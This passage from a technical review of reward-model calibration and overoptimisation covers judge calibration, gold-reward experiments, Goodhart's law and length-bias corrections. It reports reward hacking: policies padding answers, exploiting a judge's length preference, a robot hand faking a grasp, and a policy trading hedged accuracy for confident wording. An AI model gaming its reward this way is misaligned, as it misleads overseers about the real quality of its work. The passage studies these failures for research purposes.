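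*WildReward* also reports its 2.76 per cent error after Platt scaling. On the same benchmark, it reports 8.81 per cent for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Accuracy was higher for pairs with larger score gaps. About half of the pairs had scores that differed by more than 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87 per cent.

*WildReward* also shows how labels can build in a wrong criterion. Its training data came from chat logs, and a language model classified each user's next message by how satisfied the user seemed. Some users complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a dangerous request. The researchers corrected about 572 of these labels in a dataset of 186,000. In tests of the smaller version of the reward model, the corrections raised the rate at which it preferred the proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. They also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer from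 97 to 72 per cent. Calibrating the uncorrected model to the users' complaints would have left it preferring the dangerous answers.

### A judge calibrated before training and checked during it

A preference probability compares two responses, so even a perfectly calibrated one doesn't show whether either response is good enough to use. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* criticises Bradley-Terry models for this limitation, which makes it hard for developers to choose a score above which to accept a response. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* instead uses a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and it tests whether the estimate stays calibrated while a policy trains on it.

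The judge is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. It receives a maths problem and an answer, without the reference solution, and has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". Language models can favour an option because of its place in the list, so the researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then apply Platt scaling to the log-odds of the average p, which are log(p / (1 − p)):

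reward = sigmoid(1.036 × log-odds − 0.556)

The slope is close to 1, so the correction mainly shifts the estimates down. A raw probability of 0.9 becomes 0.85, and 0.5 becomes 0.36. The researchers fitted the two numbers to 1,024 labelled maths answers from four other language models and didn't change them afterwards.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. At each of 100 training steps it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers. Each answer was checked against an answer key, but the results did not affect training. In a separate run, the policy trained against a comparison judge with the same underlying language model, prompt, averaging and calibration data. This judge used the language model's ordinary next-word probabilities for the letters that labelled the options, rather than a special output layer.

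| Measured on the policy's own answers | Decision judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. A lower score is better. Always guessing the overall success rate would give a poor Brier score, so the decision judge's advantage on both measures is more informative than its calibration error alone.

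The researchers found no sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. The gap between the decision judge's average reward and the policy's true accuracy did not grow. The policy's answers to test problems lengthened from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056, but this probably reflects more thorough working rather than a way of exploiting the judge, because a policy trained directly on the answer key reached 1,049 tokens.

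The run was short, however. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the two reward models also agreed at 25,600 samples and diverged only after about 150,000. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a longer run might have exposed errors that this one did not. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, which may have made it harder to exploit.

### Why better calibration hardly changed the policy

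On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, training with the decision judge raised accuracy from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent. Training on the answer key gave 76.9 per cent and random rewards gave 72.8 per cent, so the judge's rewards produced most of the gain. The comparison judge had almost twice the calibration error, yet the policy trained with it reached 75.5 per cent. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.5 to 3.1, and the researchers do not claim that the decision judge trained a better policy.

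They attribute this partly to the training data. In 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so better ranking could help only in the remaining groups. When just one of the eight answers was correct, the decision judge ranked it highest 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for the comparison judge.

The training method also makes some calibration errors harmless. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that rates all eight answers to a problem 0.1 too low produces the same policy update as one that rates them correctly, although the measured calibration error still includes the mistake in full.

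### Where the calibration failed

The calibration held for a new policy but not for a harder set of problems. In another run, the researchers trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems that it had originally solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge assigned the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 per cent were correct, compared with 36 per cent of the answers used for calibration. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent after training on the answer key for the same problems, though the difference could be due to chance.

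This raises a doubt about the result on the full set of 5,584 problems, where the judge was too cautious on average. The hard problems make up 31 per cent of that set. If the judge overrated answers to them by 0.11 there too, it must have underrated answers to the others by about 0.12 to give an overall gap of −0.05. The two errors would then partly cancel in the average. The paper suggests recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but this had not yet been tried.

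The same two calibration numbers reduced the judge's error in all four other subjects the researchers tested, but only slightly for computer code, from 0.162 to 0.142. Refitting them on 100 labelled code answers reduced the error for code to 0.090. Before calibration, code that the judge rated above 0.9 was correct only 74 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it, so it can miss rare cases that break a program. Calibration can make the judge less confident about such code, but it doesn't help the judge find the bug.

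All the training runs were on mathematics and used the same small policy, with only one run per reward. The company that ran the study, FuturixAI, also built the judge.

### Two different criteria

Bai and colleagues' reward model became less reliable over a long period of training, while the decision judge's calibration largely held over a short one. The judge's task was also easier because maths problems, unlike helpful conversations, have definite solutions. The two studies differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from them which difference mattered.

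The two scores also predict different things. The decision judge predicts whether the final answer is correct, which is close to what someone with a maths problem wants to know, and every prediction could be checked against an answer key. Anthropic's reward model predicts which reply a crowd worker will choose, and crowd workers sometimes chose replies with dead links.

If researchers calibrated the decision judge on the workers' choices instead, it could reach the same calibration error of 0.074 while the policy learned to add more dead links.

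## Optimising against a known true reward: the gold-reward experiments

When Bai and colleagues saw the scores of two reward models diverge, they could not tell how good the policy's replies were, because neither model was the criterion. They would have needed new human comparisons, and a great many of them to plot a precise curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human labellers. The gold model labels every comparison, and smaller reward models, the proxies, are trained on those labels. The researchers optimise a policy against a proxy and then score the results with the gold model, which requires no new human comparisons.

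### The set-up

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model from the GPT-3 family, trained on human-written answers, wrote pairs of responses to general instructions. The researchers marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and kept 10 per cent for testing.

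The gold-reward experiments optimised the proxy score using either best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, or reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

### The shape of overoptimisation

Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

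best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes how much early optimisation helps, and b describes how quickly that benefit shrinks as optimisation continues. Suppose that a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and falls to 0.53 by 60,000 samples. If b were 0.1, the gain would be 1.53 at 60,000 samples and still rising.

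The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for the very start of training.

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted every proxy, and only *b* changed, falling as the proxies grew. More data also helped, though less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

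A larger policy did not overoptimise more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better at the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At a given divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Rescaling the training reward is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient, so it would presumably also just move the stopping point along the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

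Divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same gain. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

### Recalibration after the fact

Gao and colleagues normalised and recalibrated their scores. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

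The proxies needed a further correction because their training labels left out the gold model's uncertainty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.1 more than its rival should win about 52 per cent of the time, but in this data it always won, so the proxies became overconfident. The team therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predictions best fit the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set.

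All of this happened after the experiments, so it affected the graphs and not the policies. Doing it beforehand would not have changed any best-of-n choice, and would probably have changed reinforcement learning very little. With no KL penalty to weigh against the score, a constant multiplier only scales the training loss, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels such scaling when it sets its step sizes.

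The graphs therefore show proxy scores with a sensible zero and a fitted scale, yet the gold score still starts to fall while the proxy scores keep rising. Multiplying the proxy scores by a single positive number can make their curve steeper or flatter, but it can't make a rising curve fall.

### The part that calibration can repair

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores arises because choosing a response for its high proxy score favours responses that the proxy happens to overrate.

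Suppose that the proxy score S is the gold reward G plus noise Z. The noise is independent of the gold reward, and both have a normal distribution with mean 0. Define

w = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

and consider the difference G − wS. Its covariance with S is Var(G) − w × (Var(G) + Var(Z)), which is zero because of how w is defined. When two variables are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. Knowing S therefore tells us nothing about G − wS, which still averages 0, and so

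average gold reward given S = w × S

If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, w is one half. A response whose proxy score is 2 above the mean then has, on average, a gold reward 1 above the mean, and noise accounts for the other point. Gao and colleagues prove the formula for any means and show that it holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within narrow limits.

The following table applies this to best-of-n, with a variance of 1 for both the gold reward and the noise.

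| n | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average gold reward | Average gold reward if the gold model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Halving the proxy scores turns the second column into the third. This corrects the forecast, but the same responses still score highest. To get from the third column to the fourth, a developer needs a less noisy proxy.

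Decision analysts call the overestimate the optimiser's curse. In *The Optimizer’s Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if no individual estimate is biased. In their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the shortfall grows to about 2.

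Estimates are unbiased if, among options with the same true value, they average out to that value. Calibration instead requires that options with the same estimate have true values that average out to it. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with the value expected beforehand. When the distributions are normal, this gives the shrinkage formula above, and the resulting estimates are calibrated.

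Calibrated forecasts of the gold reward are useful. For example, a developer who wants to release only responses with an expected gold reward above 1.5 would wrongly accept a response with a proxy score of 2 if that score had not been shrunk.

Shrinkage changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* make this point in its comments. Suppose the proxy's noise has a variance of 1 for short answers and 3 for long ones, while the gold reward has mean 0 and variance 1 for both. A short answer that scores 2 then has an expected gold reward of 1, and a long answer that scores 3 has an expected gold reward of only 0.75, so the short answer is the better choice. But to work this out, the developer has to know how noisy the proxy is for each kind of answer, which can't be read from the score alone.

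### Why the gold score falls

In the noise model, more optimisation always helps, because the factor w is positive and any increase in the winner's proxy score therefore raises its expected gold reward. The model can explain a smaller gain than expected, but not a loss. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise in their experiments violated the model's assumptions or something besides noise was involved. The first is possible because *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful.

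Raising n in best-of-n sampling only shifts the choice towards the starting policy's responses with higher proxy scores. If the average gold score never decreased as the proxy score rose, raising n could never lower the average gold score of the chosen response. So if the best-of-n curve turns down, there must be a range of high proxy scores in which a higher proxy score goes with a lower gold score on average. Responses in this range are rare. The winner of a best-of-1,000 draw typically comes from the top fraction of a per cent, so a calibration set of a few hundred ordinary responses might contain none of them.

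With enough gold labels for such responses, isotonic regression would give them all the same score, as it did in the three-answer example. Best-of-n would then choose among them at random, which would stop the gold score from falling but would not raise it.

The adage behind these results is Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which it can happen:

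- Regressional: selecting for the measure also selects for its noise, as in the shrinkage example. Any inexact measure has this problem.
- Extremal: optimisation leads into a region where the measure's usual relationship to the goal breaks down. A straight line may fit the observed range well and fail beyond it, or a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register has not taught anybody anything.
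- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure. In the (possibly invented) standard example, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret their curves. They attribute the shortfall in the early gains, described by a, to regressional effects. They attribute the fall, described by b, mostly to extremal effects, in which the policy's responses move away from anything in the proxy's training data and the proxy scores them less accurately. Causal effects would look much like regressional ones in their data. One could arise if informative answers tend to be long, because the proxy may then reward length and the policy may add words without adding information.

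This reading is plausible, and it fits the finding that b shrinks as proxies get larger and presumably more robust. But the experiments vary only model sizes, amounts of data and optimisation pressure, so they don't isolate a mechanism, and heavy-tailed noise could contribute to the same fall. Adversarial effects, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, were probably absent because models of that generation were too weak to produce them. Gao and colleagues caution that the fitted curves may not hold for policies capable of such manipulation.

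If the developer collects new labels and retrains the proxy k times during reinforcement learning, the fitted formula predicts a final gold score that is higher by b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. Retraining would then offset part of the fall, which agrees with the benefit that Bai and colleagues found in fresh comparisons. It would not recover the losses in a. Shrinking the scores does not recover them either, though it does correct the forecast for them.

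### What more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how much extra comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The largest achievable gain, they argue, grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy.

The rule comes from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits apply:

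- A policy that stays within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows every gold reward. This is close to what one gets by choosing the best of e^K random responses.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data reveal nothing about the rest, so each of those has only an average expected reward. If a fraction p of responses are suitable for a given prompt, the informed choice is among about 2pM of them, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

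The lower of the two limits sets the ceiling. This holds however the developer turns comparisons into scores, so recalibration cannot raise the ceiling.

In the second half of the proof, Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, using as their proxy the expected gold reward of each response given all the comparison data. This proxy is calibrated by definition, and any policy's expected proxy score equals its expected gold reward. There is therefore no optimiser's curse to correct, but the ceiling remains because information about which responses are good is missing.

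The researchers then tested the rule in a larger version of the earlier experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

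For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The pattern persisted when the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy.

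The exact form of the relationship is uncertain. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well as one in √(log M), and with noisy labels it fitted very slightly better. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin. Returns diminish severely in either case. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by 41 per cent, and doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 would take a trillion. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real percentages would differ.

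So labels are expensive but improve the policy, whereas rescaling the scores at a given level of optimisation leaves it unchanged. The rule also gives some guidance on how hard to optimise. The useful divergence grows with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. Optimising beyond the useful divergence wastes effort if the proxy is perfectly calibrated, and can make the policy worse if the proxy is an ordinary trained one.

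This result has several limitations in practice. Aouad and colleagues found the peak by consulting the gold model at every n, but a developer with only a proxy can't tell where the peak is. The gold scores were not quite normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined. The researchers also trained no policies, and they list tests with human preferences as future work.

### The gold model is right by definition

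Both studies measure how badly a proxy mispredicts its criterion when the proxy is optimised. The researchers chose the gold model as that criterion, so the experiments could not show that it was the wrong one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second source of overoptimisation that their design leaves out, the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

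The gold model in their experiments was trained on the judgements of InstructGPT's labellers, so the experiments treated any mistaken preference it learned from them as correct. It also came from the same family of language models as the proxies, so blind spots they all shared would not have appeared as a gap between proxy and gold scores.

In one of the printed examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", the traditional answer, which has a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. The low gold score correctly marks that choice as a failure of the proxy.

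With 30,000 samples, the proxy chose an answer that describes a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The answer's gold score is 0.55, so it counts as better than the sponge in this experiment. A perfectly calibrated copy of the gold model would make the same choice.

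## Removing a known bias: response length

A transformation that uses only the score must treat two responses with the same score alike, even if padding raised one of the scores. A developer who knows that a reward model overvalues some visible feature, such as length (the best-studied case), can also use that feature in the correction, and can then change which response ranks first.

### How reward models come to favour long answers

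Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions, and synthetic conversations. In all three, the longer response was preferred slightly more often. The reward models learned a much stronger link between length and preference. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, although the reward model agreed with the raters on only 61.5 per cent of comparisons. Length is a partly valid clue to quality, since a longer answer may contain more information, and it is probably easier to learn than correctness.

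The team then trained policies against these reward models with PPO, which lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the gain in score came from length, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Gains within bands made up 2 per cent of the total gain for WebGPT, 27 per cent for the conversations and 53 per cent for the technical questions. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from before and after training fell in the same bands. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the within-band share rose to 15 per cent.

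In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy in 56 per cent of WebGPT comparisons, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on the formula did, and those won only 48 per cent of the time.

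Normalising the scores did not remove the length bias. Subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, but tripling the KL coefficient had much the same effect (120 tokens). Answers were shorter because the policy had changed less during training, and length still accounted for about the same share of the gain.

Balancing the training data by length brought the WebGPT correlation down to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing.

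Newer reward models don't all favour longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older model rewards verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it. But *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) analyses five models and finds that all of them prefer the longer candidate when comparing short descriptions of scenarios. A developer therefore has to measure a model's length bias before correcting it.

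### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, propose a correction that needs no retraining and no new labels. They assume that a score has two parts:

score = quality + bias(length)

They estimate the bias at a given length by the average score of responses of about that length, and subtract it. The simplest version averages all responses within a fixed distance in characters. A small distance leaves too few responses to average, and a large one blurs the curve, so the main version uses locally weighted regression. For a response of length L, it works as follows:

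1. Take the scored responses closest to L in length, for example the nearest third of the dataset.
2. Give each one the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from L and D is the distance of the furthest one taken. A response of exactly length L has weight 1, and the furthest has weight 0.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted scores and read off its value at L.
4. Reduce the weight of responses whose scores lie far from the fitted curve, and fit again. The researchers repeat this three times.
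5. Subtract the final value from the response's score.

Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues call this calibration, but it uses no labels, so it is closer to the centring in OpenAI's summarisation work. Unlike that centring, it subtracts an amount that depends on the response's length. It can therefore reverse the ranking of two responses to the same prompt, which an increasing transformation of the score cannot do.

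The method depends on the assumption that, on average, quality does not vary with length. In general,

average score at length L = average quality at length L + bias(L)

and the subtraction removes both terms on the right. Suppose that scores rise by 1 point between 100 and 400 words, and that 0.6 of this reflects better content. The correction takes away the full point, so it underrates the longer responses by 0.6. The scores and lengths alone can't reveal how much of the rise is bias.

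Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. This confirms only that the subtraction removed the correlation, which it would have done even if long answers had deserved their higher scores.

### Results on benchmarks, rankings and training

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.93 points on RewardBench over the 33 models, or 3.11 when they first applied a fixed penalty per character. Without the penalty, the correction lowered the scores of five models, by about a point at most. Models with a stronger preference for length tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.47 overall and 0.76 on a difficult subset called Chat Hard.

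These gains overstate the improvement, because RewardBench itself favours short answers. Always choosing the shorter response would score 60 per cent overall and 90 per cent on Chat Hard, so removing a reward model's preference for long answers is bound to raise its score there. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which leaves the reward model preferring short answers.

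A second test used reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat assistants. The researchers compared these rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correction generally improved agreement, and the best corrected reward model reached a rank correlation of 0.975 with one version of the Arena ranking. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character was less dependable, because reward models score on different scales.

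For the training test, two language models each wrote five responses per instruction for about 60,000 instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst of each set of five. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward signal.

| Language model and reward model | Win rate, original scores | Win rate, corrected scores | Characters per answer, original | Characters per answer, corrected |
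|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The win rates come from a version of AlpacaEval that discounts length, so they partly show that two length corrections agree. Eight other benchmarks give more independent evidence. DPO lowered the models' average on these, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and correcting the scores reduced the drop. The simple fixed penalty achieved most of the improvement in this test. For example, it reached a win rate of 48.4 per cent for Llama with the GRM reward model.

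Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the correction again with best-of-n. On AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction left all four of the newer reward models favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length preference. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same four favoured longer answers more strongly than before the correction, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

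One possible cause is the arbitrary offset that a reward model can have for each prompt. Suppose every answer to an essay question scores 2 points more than every answer to a trivia question. Essay answers are longer, so the fitted curve attributes the 2 points to length. Subtracting the curve then penalises the longer answers to each question, even if the reward model had no preference for length among answers to the same question. *One Bias After Another* avoids this by comparing long and short responses to the same prompt and removing the difference from the reward model's internal state. When Lamparth and colleagues tested that method on AlpacaEval, it moved the correlation between length and reward within prompts towards zero for all five reward models and improved the results for four.

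### A padded answer and a necessary one

Suppose that 100-word responses score 1.0 on average and 400-word responses score 2.0. One user asks for the date the Berlin Wall fell, and another asks how to change a bicycle tyre for the first time.

| Response | Words | Original score | Average at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, with brief context | 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
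| Date, with padding | 400 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Tyre instructions, two steps missing | 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Tyre instructions, complete | 400 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The original scores rank the longer response first both times, and the corrected scores rank the shorter one first both times, so the correction helps the first user and harms the second.

Huang and colleagues recognise that their assumption can fail for some sets of prompts, such as a set where every prompt asks for a concise answer. They let the developer multiply the subtracted amount by a constant. No constant works for both users here, because below 0.6 both get the long response and above 0.6 both get the short one. The two pairs of responses have identical scores and lengths, so no correction based only on score and length could serve both users, and the developer would need to know something about the requests.

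Somebody also has to decide that a preference for length is a bias. If the raters really prefer padded answers, subtracting the length term replaces their criterion with the developer's. That may be a good decision, but the developer needs grounds other than the scores to justify it.

AlpacaEval's developers at first did not control for length because, in the data they had analysed, people preferred longer responses much as the judge did. They changed their minds after the public leaderboard showed that AI systems could exploit the judge's preference far more than they could probably have exploited people's.

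### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the new version. An LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the researchers fit a regression to its choices:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The length term is a coefficient times tanh(z), where z is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference counts only slightly more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing the probabilities gives the corrected win rate.

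For example, a model might have a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 1, and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term is 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.36 and the win rate is 59 per cent. Without the length term, the win rate is 40 per cent.

In the original benchmark, a version of GPT-4 won between 22.9 and 64.3 per cent of comparisons, depending on whether its instructions asked for concise or detailed answers. After the correction, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the evidence for a real difference is inconclusive (p = 0.07).

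The correction also created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent.

Besides the scores, the method from Huang and colleagues needs only the response lengths and the decision to discount them. This regression also needs to know which model wrote each answer and which instruction it followed. It corrects a model's overall win rate, so it can't be applied directly to a single new response during training. Dubois and colleagues state its simplifying assumption, that people want to compare models as if their answers had the same length. This assumption may not hold for someone who needs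 full tyre instructions.

### Correcting with people's votes

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) add new information about what people prefer. They noticed that reward models scored some language models much higher than their Chatbot Arena ratings justified. The Arena uses Elo ratings, originally devised for chess, in which a 100-point gap means the higher-rated side should win 64 per cent of the time.

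The researchers take an overvalued model and a reference model, and find the constant to add to every score of the overvalued model so that its average predicted win rate against the reference model matches the Arena's. Suppose the reward model predicts an 80 per cent win rate, with the same score gap on every prompt, and the Arena ratings imply 40 per cent. The constant is then log(0.4/0.6) − log(0.8/0.2), or about −1.8.

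All of the overvalued model's responses receive the same adjustment, so the adjustment alone can't change which of them ranks first. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the adjusted scores to relabel about 20,000 pairs of responses, one from each model, and retrain the reward model on them. The accuracy of one reward model, Skywork, rose from 69.9 to 71.5 per cent on RM-Bench, and from 68.7 to 73.9 per cent on the benchmark's chat questions. Retraining on the same pairs without the adjustment gave 70.0 and 68.9 per cent, so almost all of the gain came from the Arena ratings.

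The most miscalibrated reward models improved the most here too. Across different pairs of language models, the correlation between the initial mismatch and the improvement was 0.75. The reward model that started closest to the Arena's win rates became slightly less accurate.

Unlike subtracting a length term, the adjustment Zhu and colleagues used does not require naming the feature that caused the overvaluation. But it is crude, because it penalises everything the overvalued model wrote, including its emojis. In the original labels, emojis occurred 2.4 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones, and after relabelling only 0.6 times as often. Because of that penalty, the drop does not show that Arena voters dislike emojis. The ratio for length hardly changed, from 1.05 to 1.06.

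Someone also has to accept the Arena's votes as the criterion. Dubois and colleagues use the Arena as their standard, but they warn that its voters may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

### What policies do once length costs them

If a policy can no longer raise its score by writing more, it may exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

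With the largest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. Accuracy stayed at about 61 per cent on multiple-choice questions but fell from 56 to 41 per cent on open trivia questions, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 per cent. Training without the penalty had left both figures near their starting values, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, did not change significantly.

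Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy shifted from length to confidence. They suggest that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and that a length penalty further favours dropping the hedges. This is plausible, but they did not check directly whether confident wording earned the policy more reward. The 15-point loss of accuracy also contributed more to the growing gap between confidence and accuracy than the 4-point rise in confidence did. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and a fixed penalty, so the correction from Huang and colleagues might have different side effects.

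The usual tests of a length correction would miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if it includes the true reward of every response. The same corrected reward model can lead to either outcome, depending on the policy that training starts from. They surveyed 30 published corrections for reward-model biases, and none reported enough evidence to tell the two outcomes apart. They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two starting policies, with best-of-n or a short training run, and measuring confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers as well as length and quality. This test can still miss a bias that moves to a feature nobody measured.

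## Compressing high scores: log-sigmoid, reference-relative and quantile rewards

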